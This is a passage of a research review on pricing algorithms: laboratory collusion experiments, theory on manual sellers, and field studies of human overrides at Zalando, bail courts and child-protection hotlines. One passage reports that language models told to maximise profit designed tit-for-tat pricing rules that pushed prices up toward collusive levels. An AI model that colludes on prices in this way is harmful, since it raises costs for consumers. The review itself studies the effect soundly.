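With three firms, a single algorithm tended to lower prices. After a mismatch, the algorithm returns to a price of 4 only once all three firms have charged 1, and both people then have to raise their prices to 4 as well. Most pairs of people failed to coordinate and ended up charging 1. When a second algorithm replaced one of the two people, the average price rose from 1.32 to 2.48. This was not significantly different from the average of 2.26 in simulated markets with three algorithms.

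With three firms, undercutting also earns more than cooperating, whereas with two firms it earns less. If all three charge 4, each earns 80 per round. A person who faces two algorithms can instead charge 3 and earn 180, then charge 1 along with them in the next round and earn 20. Repeating this cycle earns an average of 100 per round. An estimated 48 per cent of people still cooperated with the two algorithms, and 29 per cent used the cycle, the same share as in two-firm markets.

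A rule that nobody can exploit does not necessarily keep prices higher. Werner also matched people with pairs of more complex algorithms that punished for longer, so that people could do no better than charge 4. Prices were lower than with win-stay lose-shift, possibly because people found the rules harder to understand, and committing to a rule can only influence rivals who work out what it is.

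In *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, Normann and Sternberg (2021) found that a single algorithm could raise prices in a three-firm market. Their 309 participants chose between a high price of 100 and a low price of 60. Each firm earned 800 if all three charged the high price and 480 if all three charged the low one. A firm that undercut two high-priced rivals earned 1,440. As in Werner's experiment, the algorithm earned money for a participant who made no decisions.

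The algorithm used a version of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other side. It charged the high price in the first round. After that, it charged the high price whenever both rivals had done so in the previous round, half the time if only one had, and never if neither had. Some participants knew whether their market had an algorithm, and others knew only that there was a 50 per cent chance of one. The table gives the share of firms charging the high price in rounds 6 to 19, including the algorithm's own choices.

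| Market | All supergames | Last supergame |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, participants unsure | 18.7% | 21.8% |
| Two people and an algorithm, participants unsure | 33.7% | 50.6% |
| Three people, participants sure | 26.2% | 27.7% |
| Two people and an algorithm, participants sure | 28.2% | 38.1% |

The algorithm's effect was statistically significant when participants were unsure whether they faced one, but not when they knew. Knowing about the algorithm had no significant effect of its own, so the smaller gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. Participants who were unsure put the chance of an algorithm higher when there was none (58 per cent on average) than when there was one (46 per cent), apparently because they associated cooperation with people.

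The algorithm seems to have helped firms cooperate by reducing doubt about what the others would do, since its punishment was fairly mild. Normann and Sternberg calculated the minimum probability of another round that makes cooperation worthwhile, if people cooperate until the first price cut and never again afterwards. It is 0.67 with three people and 0.69 with two people and the algorithm, whose forgiveness makes a price cut slightly more profitable. But players cannot be sure that others will cooperate at all. If each of the other people is as likely to charge the low price throughout as to cooperate in this way, the same payoffs give thresholds of about 0.89 with three people and 0.81 with two people and the algorithm.

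This result probably differs from Werner's three-firm result because of both the rule and the market. Normann and Sternberg's algorithm sometimes charged the high price when only one rival had, whereas win-stay lose-shift drops to a price of 1 unless all firms charged the same price. People also had only two prices to choose from, which made coordination easier. But *Hybrid collusion*, another version of the paper, reports no significant differences in four-firm markets.

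According to Collina and colleagues, Schauer and Schnurr's laboratory study *Competition and Collaboration between Human and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Markets* (2023) also found that prices in markets mixing people and algorithms can fall below those in all-human markets, because people and algorithms have trouble coordinating. Werner gives the same explanation for the low prices with two people and one algorithm.

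### Why it matters who chooses the algorithm

Nobody could override the algorithm in Normann and colleagues' Outsourcing treatment either, but participants chose whether to adopt it, and by the last supergame prices were lower than with no algorithm. Markets with fewer adopters brought the average down. Dividing the two firms' combined profit, reported in the previous section, by the 60 customers gives the market price, which in the last supergame averaged 4 with two adopters, about 2.9 with one and about 1.4 with none.

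More than a quarter of the markets had no adopters. If they had matched the Baseline average of 3.12, the overall average in Outsourcing would have been about 3.2, slightly above Baseline instead of below it. The shortfall therefore came from these markets, where the option to use the algorithm may have changed how people behaved even though nobody took it. In an experiment that assigns the algorithm, people in all-human markets haven't turned it down and don't have to guess whether their opponent did.

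By contrast, prices in mixed markets, where only one of the two firms had the algorithm, were similar in both experiments. Across all supergames, the average works out at about 2.5 in Outsourcing, compared with 2.61 in Werner's two-firm markets. Whether a researcher or the participants decided who had the algorithm seems to have mattered little for prices in these markets. However, the experiments differed in other ways, and the similar averages could come from different mixes of people who cooperated and people who undercut.

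Assigning the algorithm to a firm also doesn't show whether firms would choose to adopt it. Normann and Sternberg's algorithm increased the market's total profit, but its user earned less than the other firms, so each firm would prefer another to adopt it first. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the algorithm, but if firms can refuse it, the market may end up without one.

### When sellers write their own rules

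Hillenbrand and colleagues gave sellers more control over the rule, but none over individual prices once play began. Their results cover 966 people, recruited online in December 2025 and matched in 483 fixed pairs. In each period, the seller with the lower price sold one unit, and a random draw settled ties. This imitates Amazon's "Buy Box", which shows shoppers the winning seller's offer. The two sellers' rules took turns changing prices.

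A rule consisted of an opening price, a response to winning the last sale, a response to losing it, and instructions for keeping the price between 2 and 10. For example, a seller could keep the same price after winning and go one below the rival's price after losing. The dashboard allowed 67,068 distinct rules. In every treatment, sellers could revise their rules only between supergames, so the experiment cannot show how an override option would have affected prices. It does show what rules people commit to and how pricing software can influence them.

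Sellers with a plain dashboard reached an average market price of 3.43, above the competitive price of 2. The table shows how much higher or lower prices were with each added feature. For the last column, the researchers ran rules from the first supergame against rules from sellers with the plain dashboard.

| Added to the dashboard | Both sellers had it | Only one seller had it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot adviser | +0.09 | −0.05 |
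| Warning about price wars | +0.70 | +0.33 |
| Warning and a chatbot promoting high prices | +0.72 | +0.36 |
| Warning and a menu of three ready-made rules | +0.83 | +0.30 |
| Warning and one-click tit-for-tat | +1.85 | +0.63 |

Every difference except those for the neutral chatbot was statistically significant. The warning told sellers that aggressive price cuts could start a "race to the bottom" and encouraged them to think about long-run profit. Adding a chatbot or a menu to the warning did not significantly raise prices further, but adding the one-click rule did.

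The features raised prices largely by changing sellers' opening prices. After accounting for the lower of the two opening prices, the researchers found no significant differences between treatments. Under fixed rules, opening prices can last a long time, whether high or low. Suppose two sellers open at 10 and 6, and each keeps its price after winning and matches its rival after losing. The seller at 10 loses the first sale and drops to 6 at its next turn, and both then stay at 6 for the rest of the 50 periods. With an override, either seller could try to lead the price back up.

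Less aggressive rules also helped keep prices high, especially when both sellers opened high. With the plain dashboard, about 35 per cent of rules undercut the rival or lowered the seller's own price, and 8 per cent were tit-for-tat. The warning reduced the undercutting share to 25 per cent. The menu offered tit-for-tat, an undercutting rule, and a cycling rule that undercuts until it reaches the lowest price and then jumps back to 10. About 30 per cent of sellers chose the cycling rule, although few built one without the menu.

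The chatbots may have had little effect partly because sellers stopped consulting them. About three quarters of sellers with the neutral adviser used it at least once, but only a quarter used it in the last supergame. Sellers used the chatbot that promoted high prices even less. Both chatbots ran on Llama 3.3, released in December 2024, which colluded only weakly when the researchers let it set prices itself.

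In that extension, language models designed the rules instead of people. Each model had instructions to maximise its own profit, saw the results after every supergame and could revise its rule. Two copies of Llama reached lower prices than people with the plain dashboard, while pairs of the newer Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 models reached higher prices. GLM-5 with its reasoning mode switched on had the highest average price of any group. These newer models often chose tit-for-tat rules with high opening prices.

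Prices depended on which models were paired. Across 75 pairs mixing all the models and settings, the average price was 3.55, not significantly different from the average for people with the plain dashboard. In the 15 pairs where both models used reasoning, it was 5.20, about the same as for people with one-click tit-for-tat. This suggests that letting capable models design the rules could raise prices even if the sellers use different models, though 15 pairs is a small sample and stronger models have come out since.

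Sellers in this experiment could choose any pricing rule, but a few sentences on the dashboard still led them to set higher prices. Hillenbrand and colleagues argue that a software provider can influence prices through human oversight itself. However, their sellers had control only before play began. A seller who can also override individual prices has more chances both to follow the provider's advice and to undercut rivals.

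### What if one seller returns to manual pricing?

Collina and colleagues ask how much one human can disrupt a market where algorithms set all the other prices. In their model, *N* sellers offer the same product, and the lowest price wins all the sales. Prices run from 0, the competitive price, to 1, the highest that customers will pay. The sellers start with algorithms that form an equilibrium, so no seller could gain more than a negligible amount by changing strategy. One seller then switches to manual pricing, while the other sellers' algorithms stay the same.

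The researchers assume that the manual seller's pricing is "no-regret", meaning that its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. Regret is how much more the seller would have earned by charging the best single fixed price against the prices that rivals actually charged. If the best fixed price, 0.6, would have earned 30 over 100 rounds and the seller earned 28, the regret is 2, or 0.02 per round.

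This assumption limits how high the rivals' prices can be. Suppose the manual seller earns an average of *c* per round in a long game. A fixed price *p* would have earned *p* whenever every rival charged more, so no-regret play requires

*c* ≥ *p* × (share of rounds in which every rival charges more than *p*)

The share is therefore at most *c*/*p*, and like any share it is at most 1. Adding up these limits over all prices from 0 to 1 gives a limit on the average of the lowest rival price:

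*c* + ∫ (*c*/*p*) d*p*, taken from *c* to 1, = *c* × (1 + ln(1/*c*))

Here, ln is the natural logarithm. The market price cannot exceed the lowest rival price, so the same limit applies to it.

The original equilibrium limits *c*. All *N* sellers together earn at most 1 per round, so the one with the lowest profit earns at most 1/*N*. Because the algorithms were in equilibrium, that seller cannot earn noticeably more by pricing manually. Setting *c* to 1/*N* gives a maximum market price of (1 + ln *N*)/*N*.

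The theorem covers any seller whose profit was no higher than the median, but the formula is then exact only up to a constant factor. With ten sellers, the limit is 0.33 if the seller with the lowest profit switches to manual pricing, and the same reasoning gives about 0.47 if a seller near the median does. No such limit applies to the seller with the highest profit. Collina and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which the other sellers punish one another for price cuts but never react to the most profitable seller, so the price stays near 1 when that seller switches to manual pricing.

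If *M* sellers set prices manually, with *M* at least 2, the market price in a long game is at most about *M*/e^(*M* − 1), where e is about 2.718. This second limit holds whichever sellers they are and whatever strategies the others use. The table gives both limits as fractions of the highest possible price.

| Number of sellers | One of them goes manual | This many go manual, in a market of any size |
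|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.001 |

The limit for one manual seller is of little use for predicting prices in two-firm markets. In a market with a maximum price of 4, a limit of 0.85 scales to about 3.4, which is higher than the average price in any of Werner's markets that included a person. These figures are also upper bounds rather than forecasts, because the market price falls to 0 if the other algorithms respond to the first price cut by charging 0 permanently, as they may in some equilibria.

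Still, an algorithm could reach the ceiling for two firms. Suppose it responds to a price cut by charging 1 half the time and a random price between 0.5 and 1 otherwise. With the right odds, the manual seller earns about 0.5 from any price in that range. This equals its share of the collusive profit, so it has nothing to gain from leaving the collusive arrangement. A slight change in the odds makes a price just below 1 the manual seller's best choice, and the market price averages about 0.85.

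No-regret play may not describe how people price against an algorithm well. A person who always charges 4 against win-stay lose-shift earns 120 per round, but would have earned 180 by charging 3 against the same prices. That counts as a regret of 60 per round because the calculation leaves out how the algorithm would have responded to 3. The undercutting cycle earns only 105 but has no regret. No-regret play therefore fits the people who undercut in Werner's two-firm markets, but not the 61 per cent who cooperated.

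Collina and colleagues present their result as theoretical support for experiments such as Normann and Sternberg's, but Normann and Sternberg themselves concluded that "we cannot rely on humans to discipline the collusive behavior of algorithms". The two findings are compatible because they start from different markets. Normann and Sternberg found that adding one algorithm to a market of people raised prices that had been low, while Collina and colleagues find in theory that adding one person to a market of algorithms lowers prices that had been high.

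The result also depends on the algorithms keeping to their original plans. Those plans sustain the collusive price by ensuring that no seller can profit by leaving, so the algorithms must hold down the manual seller's earnings even though that lowers the market price. Algorithms that detect the change and settle into a new equilibrium don't have to do this. With three or more sellers, for example, the algorithms can all charge 1 and let the manual seller win every sale at a price just below that, with a plan to charge 0 if any of the algorithms undercuts. Collina and colleagues prove that the price can then stay close to 1 however many sellers there are.

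A manager with the power to override might achieve something similar by calling off a punishment once a competitor has clearly switched to manual pricing. The paper does not model this, but it suggests overrides could sometimes protect a high price. But a manager who can make that exception can also undercut the other firms, so they would need some reason to expect restraint.

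## Do supervisors' overrides improve the decisions they correct?

Overrides sometimes improve an algorithm's decisions, but in the field studies that measured their average effect most directly, they gained little or did harm. When Zalando blocked all its managers' price overrides for 13 days, profit did not change significantly. In an American bail court, about nine in ten judges did worse than the risk score they could override. These cases show more directly than the laboratory markets whether the supervisor chose better than the algorithm, because the results do not depend on how one particular rival responds.

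### Price overrides at Zalando

Each week, Zalando's algorithm forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 possible discounts, then picks a discount between 0 and 70 per cent to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers, each responsible for one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, may then increase the algorithm's discount but not reduce it. Pricing managers in each country approve or reject these overrides in batches that can contain thousands of products, and check only the overall level of discount.

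In the period that Huelden and colleagues studied, managers at Zalando overrode about 7 per cent of daily prices. Sales at those prices made up about 15 per cent of revenue but only 7 per cent of profit, so they earned about half as much profit per euro as Zalando's average. This lower margin does not show that the overrides reduced profit, because managers may step in when a product is already selling badly.

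Category managers know fashion well, but they set the same discount for a product in every country, while the algorithm sets a separate discount for each country. If a coat sells well in Sweden and badly in Italy, a 40 per cent discount that suits Italy reduces profit in Sweden. The average category contains about 39,000 products, so a manager could hardly set every discount country by country.

In their first experiment, Huelden and colleagues, three of whom worked at Zalando, blocked only overrides that the company's forecasts rated in the worst half, which limited the risk to the business. The sample had 32,897 products in 12 countries, or 124,923 combinations of product and country. The researchers sorted these into 5,593 clusters of similar items and randomised whole clusters, because a shopper who finds one pair of boots at full price might buy a similar pair at a discount. For 15 days,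 products in the treatment group kept the algorithm's price even if a manager had proposed a lower one. Category managers did not know about the experiment, so they could not react to it.

Blocking these overrides raised prices by 30 per cent, or about 36 per cent if we convert the paper's logarithmic estimate exactly. Zalando sold 65 per cent fewer units of the affected products and earned 60 per cent less revenue from them, but its profit on them rose by 237 per cent.

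Profit can rise while revenue falls sharply if the discounted price barely covers the cost. Suppose a jacket costs the shop 45 euros. At a manager's price of 50 euros, the shop sells 100 jackets, for revenue of 5,000 euros and a profit of 500. At the algorithm's price of 65 euros, it sells 35, for revenue of 2,275 euros and a profit of 700. These numbers are invented, but the changes in price and units sold match those in the experiment.

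The 237 per cent figure is so high because it compares a moderate gain in euros with a small starting profit. Huelden and colleagues divided the sample in two by predicted quality. With the overrides in place, one group made a profit and the other a loss, so the two partly cancelled out. The gain from blocking was 58 per cent smaller in the better-rated group, which suggested that the forecasts could distinguish bad overrides from less bad ones.

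The second experiment covered Zalando's whole range of about 650,000 products in eight countries. This time the researchers blocked every override in the treatment group for 13 days, whatever its predicted quality. Managers proposed overrides and had them approved for about 7 per cent of product-country combinations. The table shows the effect of blocking. The last two columns divide the products with overrides by the predicted quality of those overrides.

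| | All products | Products with overrides | Worse-rated half | Better-rated half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | −0.3% | +14% | +14% | +14% |
| Units sold | −6% | −39% | −27% | −50% |
| Revenue | −4% (not significant) | −38% | −21% | −51% |
| Profit | −4% (not significant) | −13% (not significant) | +11% (not significant) | −32% |

Blocking the better-rated overrides reduced profit by about a third, so those overrides had been raising it. Blocking the others may have raised profit slightly, but the estimate is consistent with anything from a 9 per cent fall to a 30 per cent rise.

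That range is hard to reconcile with the first experiment, where blocking overrides from the same half of the ranking raised profit by 237 per cent. Huelden and colleagues attribute the lack of a significant result to lower statistical power, but low power cannot explain why the estimate itself is so much smaller. The two trials covered different countries and products, and the small starting profit inflated the first figure. Together, they are good evidence for keeping the better overrides, but less certain evidence of how much Zalando would gain by blocking the rest.

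### Sorting overrides before they take effect

Huelden and colleagues propose blocking overrides selectively. For each override, Zalando's existing tools predict the profit margin at the algorithm's price and at the manager's, so the company could rank overrides by the difference and allow only those above a cut-off. Other firms with a demand forecast could do the same.

An algorithm's forecasts may help show when a manager should overrule it, even though the algorithm already uses them to set prices. One reason is that Zalando limits its algorithm's choices, including the maximum discount and the maximum change from one week to the next. These limits prevent overly large price changes based on uncertain forecasts, but managers can exceed them. Huelden and colleagues argue that an override is most likely to help when the manager wants a larger discount than the limits allow and the forecast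 also supports one.

If that is right, Zalando might get some of the profit from good overrides without a manager, by loosening the limits and letting the algorithm choose the larger discount itself. The experiments cannot show how much, because they compared managers with the algorithm under its usual limits. Letting the algorithm exceed those limits only where a manager agrees might still be safer than loosening them everywhere.

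Ranking overrides by forecast can also block good ones. A manager who knows something that the forecasts miss may propose a price with a poor forecast, and the filter would then reject the kind of override that justifies having a manager. In the first experiment, such overrides were evidently too rare, or had too little effect, to outweigh the bad ones, but they could matter more during a sudden change in fashion.

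The evidence on uniform discounts is indirect too. In both experiments, blocking overrides made a product's discount vary more between countries, as we would expect if the algorithm tailors prices and managers do not. But managers could not set a separate discount for each country in either experiment, so we do not know how much profit the uniform discounts cost.

Trials of about two weeks may also make the algorithm look better than it is. In interviews, managers and others at Zalando confirmed that category managers sometimes discount a product to clear excess stock. If the company blocks that discount, it earns more on each item it sells but keeps more unsold items, and it may have to cut their price further at the end of the season. The trial would end before any such loss occurred. The better-rated overrides could then be worth even more than the experiment indicated, and some of the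 worse-rated ones might be worthwhile.

The March 2024 paper appears to be the latest version. A later summary on a co-author's website, *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, reaches the same conclusion. Zalando had not settled the matter by September 2024, when Gouttes (2024) listed human interactions as the first of two challenges in slides on the company's pricing system, *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans*.

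### New products and old ones

Whether an override helps can depend on where the product is in its life cycle. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment by a retailer of replacement car parts, whose merchants could override a data-driven decision tool. On average, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent, but they raised it for products in the growth stage while reducing it for mature and declining ones.

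This pattern makes sense if merchants' knowledge adds the most when the sales record is short. A part for a recent car model has little sales history, but a merchant may have a good idea of how many of those cars will soon need repairs. When a part has sold steadily for ten years, the tool has plenty of data and the merchant has less to add. The finding is an average for each stage, so some overrides for mature products may still have been good.

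A retailer could turn this into a rule by allowing overrides only for growing products. This rule would be cruder than Zalando's ranking because it treats every override of a growing product alike. But it does not use the algorithm's forecasts, so it would not reject an override because the merchant disagreed with them.

### Bail judges and a risk score

Judges' overrides are much harder to evaluate than pricing overrides, which a shop can test by experiment, because a court cannot observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, worked around this problem using 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020.

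Before each hearing, the judge receives a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear in court and one for being arrested again. The algorithm recommends detention if the rearrest score is 6, which it was in about 16 per cent of cases, and release otherwise. Judges overrode 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain and 12 per cent of the recommendations to release. They generally decided from the report alone, and most hearings lasted less than five minutes.

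The law gives these judges the narrow task of releasing most defendants while limiting pretrial misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends). A judge may override the algorithm simply to release more people than its designers intended, which does not make the judge worse at predicting misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores.

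Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so nobody could see whether they would have committed misconduct. The researchers estimated it in three steps:

1. Judges on the same shift receive cases more or less at random, so they see similar defendants. Take everyone below a certain risk score, and for each judge work out the share released and the rate of misconduct among those released.
2. Plot one against the other, draw a line through the judges, and extend it to a release rate of 100 per cent. The height of the line at that point estimates the rate of misconduct if every defendant below that score had gone free.
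3. Repeat this for other risk scores, to cover the range of release rates among the judges, and compare each judge with the estimate at their own rate.

The extension in the second step is usually short, because many judges release nearly all low-scoring defendants.

The line gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 per cent if every defendant were released. The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those committed misconduct. These figures imply that about 9 per cent of the detained defendants would have done so if released (0.83 × 15.9 + 0.17 × 8.8 ≈ 14.7). The detained defendants therefore seem to have been less risky on average than those released. The 9 per cent is a rough estimate. If the true overall rate were one standard error higher, at 15.7 per cent, the rate among the detained would be nearly 15 per cent, still slightly below the rate among those released.

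At the judges' own release rates, overriding the algorithm's ranking raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points compared with following it. After adjusting for the luck that can make judges with few cases look good or bad, the researchers estimated that about 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. They also estimated that 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

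The result depends heavily on the near-random assignment of cases. Without it, Angelova and colleagues could say only that between 0 and 98 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. How far they extend the line matters little. When they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for any outcome beyond that, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse. The judges also do not seem to have been pursuing a different aim, such as preventing violent crime while tolerating missed court dates. When the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse.

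These figures come from one city with a simple points-based algorithm. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on risk assessment in criminal courts and find that judges often override the assessments, but that there is little evidence on when doing so helps. They also conclude that risk scores have so far changed bail and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all.

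### When the score is wrong

A software fault at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to study whether staff would catch false risk scores, an experiment they could hardly have run on purpose. Since August 2016, the hotline's staff have seen a score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate a family. For some time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the data used to calculate the score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared them with those staff had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

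Staff often made the decision that the correct score would have supported. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low, and about 30 per cent of the others. The families most at risk should have received a "mandatory" flag, which required staff to get a supervisor's approval if they decided not to investigate. Staff investigated these families at about the same rate however low the displayed score was, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

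Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They were less likely to investigate a family whose score was inflated only when the displayed score was among the highest. They investigated 66 per cent of all families with the mandatory flag, and 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake. The need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged some overrides, or staff may have considered an unnecessary visit a smaller mistake than a missed case of abuse.

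The staff may not have noticed that the scores were wrong, since they could have produced much the same pattern by ignoring the score and reading the family's file, which still held the correct facts. But the score did appear to influence them. Before the county introduced the tool, they investigated 58 per cent of the families that would have qualified for the mandatory flag, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent. They seem to have used the score as one piece of evidence among several, which protected many families from its errors whether or not anyone spotted them.

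The recalculated score is only a prediction, so agreement with it does not prove that a decision was right. The later visits provide a partial check. Among investigated families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. This supports the hotline staff's decisions to investigate, but their decisions not to investigate cannot be checked this way because nobody visited those families.

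De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these staff had learned the job before the tool existed and were used to working from raw records. New recruits might rely on the score more. In a later version of the study, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova report that the power to override, besides helping staff catch errors, kept racial and socioeconomic disparities in decisions substantially smaller than they would have been if the algorithm had decided alone.

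### A trial with real families

The bail study compared judges who had an algorithm with the algorithm alone, so it did not test whether judges decide better with a risk score than without one. A score might improve a judge's decisions even if always following it would improve them more. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested whether a score helps people who are free to depart from it, in a randomised trial with a child-protection agency in Colorado.

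Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reported families to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. For the rest, the screen showed no score. The algorithm used the family's history with social services but not the new allegation, and it did not recommend a decision. The trial ran for 17 months and included 4,681 children. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

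Grimon and Mills then followed the children through statewide hospital records. They combined six kinds of visit that doctors associate with abuse or neglect into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see a score, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.046). Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower, though that result is less certain (p = 0.068).

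The teams achieved this by investigating different families with similar scores, not by investigating more families or more high-scoring ones. The agency left alone most of the families that the teams chose not to investigate, so later harm to those children shows how well the teams recognised which children were safe. That harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had seen a score. The difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level, but investigators also found injuries more often among the children selected by teams that had seen a score.

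The score may have helped by saving the teams the work of piecing together a family's history. Their notes mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes more often when a score was available. Almost all the benefits were in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

The law did not allow the agency to test whether the algorithm would have done better alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated the best result it could have achieved. They assumed that the agency would investigate the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores, and that nobody would be harmed by losing an investigation the workers would have ordered. Even then, the algorithm alone did no better than workers who had the score, unless investigations prevented an implausible amount of harm. The difference was not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills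 write in their abstract that people and the algorithm together "would outperform" automation. This is likely, because the assumption strongly favours the algorithm, but the trial does not establish it.

Forcing the teams to investigate every child with a top score would probably have gained little. Among top-scoring children whom teams left alone, later harm was about 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams worked without the tool and 0.1 above when they used it. With the scores, workers were mostly right about which high scores to set aside. A rule based on scores alone would also have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than workers did without a score, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for those groups.

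### What good overriders do differently

Angelova and colleagues compared the bail judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm with the rest. The two groups overrode it at similar rates, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Years of experience, a law degree, gender, race and political party made no significant difference either. The only trait that made a significant difference was a career in law enforcement. Judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. But the better group includes every judge with at least a one in ten chance of matching or beating the algorithm, so some of its members probably did worse than it.

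Judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance. So some judges are consistently better than others, and the question is what they do differently.

To find out, the researchers trained a new algorithm to predict each group's release decisions using only the facts that the original algorithm used. It imitated the judges but ignored everything else in the report. The better judges outperformed their imitation, so the extra facts they used, or the way they used them, must have helped. The weaker judges did worse than their imitation because the extra facts added more error than information to their decisions.

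Two further findings suggest where the error came from. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants, though misconduct among those they released did not fall. In a survey about setting money bail, the weaker judges also gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances. These comparisons fit the idea that good overriders respond to facts that predict the outcome and ignore those that are merely vivid, but they do not prove that attention to predictive facts makes a judge better.

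Inconsistency can be costly in business too. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023) used past prices to model each salesperson at an aluminium retailer. Profit rose when salespeople could see the price their own model would set. The model lacked their private information about a customer, but it priced more consistently from one day to the next.

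Knowing what the algorithm has already taken into account also helps supervisors. The social workers in Colorado knew that the score summarised a family's history and left out the new allegation, so they could concentrate on the allegation. Category managers at Zalando told researchers that they sometimes distrusted the algorithm because they could not see how it worked. A manager who cannot tell whether the forecast already reflects a fall in demand may cut the price for a reason the algorithm has already acted on.

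Time probably matters too. A team in Colorado could spend 15 minutes on one family, but a category manager with 39,000 products cannot give each override that much attention. Setting a single discount for every country is one way to cope, just as some hotel managers cope with frequent price advice by leaving the old price in place. If time does matter, a manager who could override only a few hundred prices a week might choose them better than one with no limit, but none of these experiments tested that.

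An organisation that wants to keep only the good overrides could select them by case, as at Zalando, by type of product, as the car-parts results suggest, or by person. The stability of the judges' results supports selecting by person, but Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably, even with hundreds of cases each. A firm that can observe the result of every decision could identify them more easily, but it would still need to let people override for long enough to build up a record.

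A permanent filter could also change how managers propose discounts. Zalando's category managers did not know about the first experiment, so they went on proposing discounts as usual. If the filter were permanent, they would soon see which of their discounts took effect. Some might think more carefully about each proposal, but others might learn to propose only discounts likely to pass the forecast-based filter, and the company would then lose their independent judgement.

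## How do overrides change what an algorithm learns and recommends?

An algorithm that learns from sales can only learn about prices that customers faced, and overrides change those prices. If managers override because they have information the algorithm lacks, the resulting sales can bias its estimates, but if they override for reasons unrelated to demand, such as being busy that week, the sales can make its estimates more accurate. Overrides can also distort the recommendations, because a designer who expects managers to ignore small price changes has a reason to make the algorithm recommend larger ones.

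Normann and colleagues used an algorithm that had stopped learning, so their experiment could not show any of these effects. The best evidence from real firms comes from nine European hotels. Most of the other evidence comes from theory and simulation.

### How a good override can mislead an algorithm

Suppose a hotel's algorithm recommends 100 euros a night. On an ordinary night, the hotel would sell 10 rooms at that price and 8 at 120 euros. On a night with a concert nearby, it would sell 16 at 100 euros and 14 at 120. The manager knows about the concerts, but the algorithm has no data on them, so the manager overrides the price only on concert nights.

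| | Price charged | Rooms sold | Revenue | Revenue at the other price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 960 |
| Concert night | 120 | 14 | 1,680 | 1,600 |

The manager picks the better price both times, but the algorithm's data show 10 sales at 100 euros and 14 at 120. If the algorithm fits a straight line to these figures, it will estimate that raising the price by 20 euros sells four more rooms, when it actually sells two fewer. It may then recommend 140 euros for every night, forecasting 18 sales. On an ordinary night the hotel would sell 6 rooms at that price, and its revenue would fall from 1,000 euros to 840.

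The problem remains even though the hotel records the price that guests actually faced, because the data don't show which nights had a concert. If the manager marked those nights, the algorithm could stop comparing them with ordinary ones. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) cites a similar remedy from research on predicting how long surgeries will take. Ibrahim and co-authors suggested giving the algorithm the adjustment a person would make for private information, instead of the person's own forecast.

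Even if the concerts were marked, the algorithm would have only one price for each kind of night, so it could not estimate how guests respond to price. It needs sales at different prices on similar nights. Suppose the algorithm has the concert dates and recommends 120 euros for those nights, but the manager is too busy to update half of the prices. The hotel then sells 16 rooms on each concert night priced at 100 euros and 14 on each one priced at 120. From these sales, the algorithm can correctly estimate that the extra 20 euros loses two rooms. Each missed update costs the hotel 80 euros but provides information that the algorithm would not get if the manager always followed its recommendations.

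### What late price changes revealed about hotel demand

In *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* (2022), Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner used such delays to estimate how guests respond to price. They had 14 months of data, including about 60,000 bookings, from the nine hotels that also appear in their later study of price advice.

The timing of price changes seemed to depend largely on managers' schedules. At one hotel, the manager made 25 per cent of price changes on Saturdays and 4 per cent on Sundays, although the recommendations changed fairly evenly through the week. About half of all price changes were bulk acceptances, in which a manager accepted every recommended price for one type of room and one week of arrivals at once.

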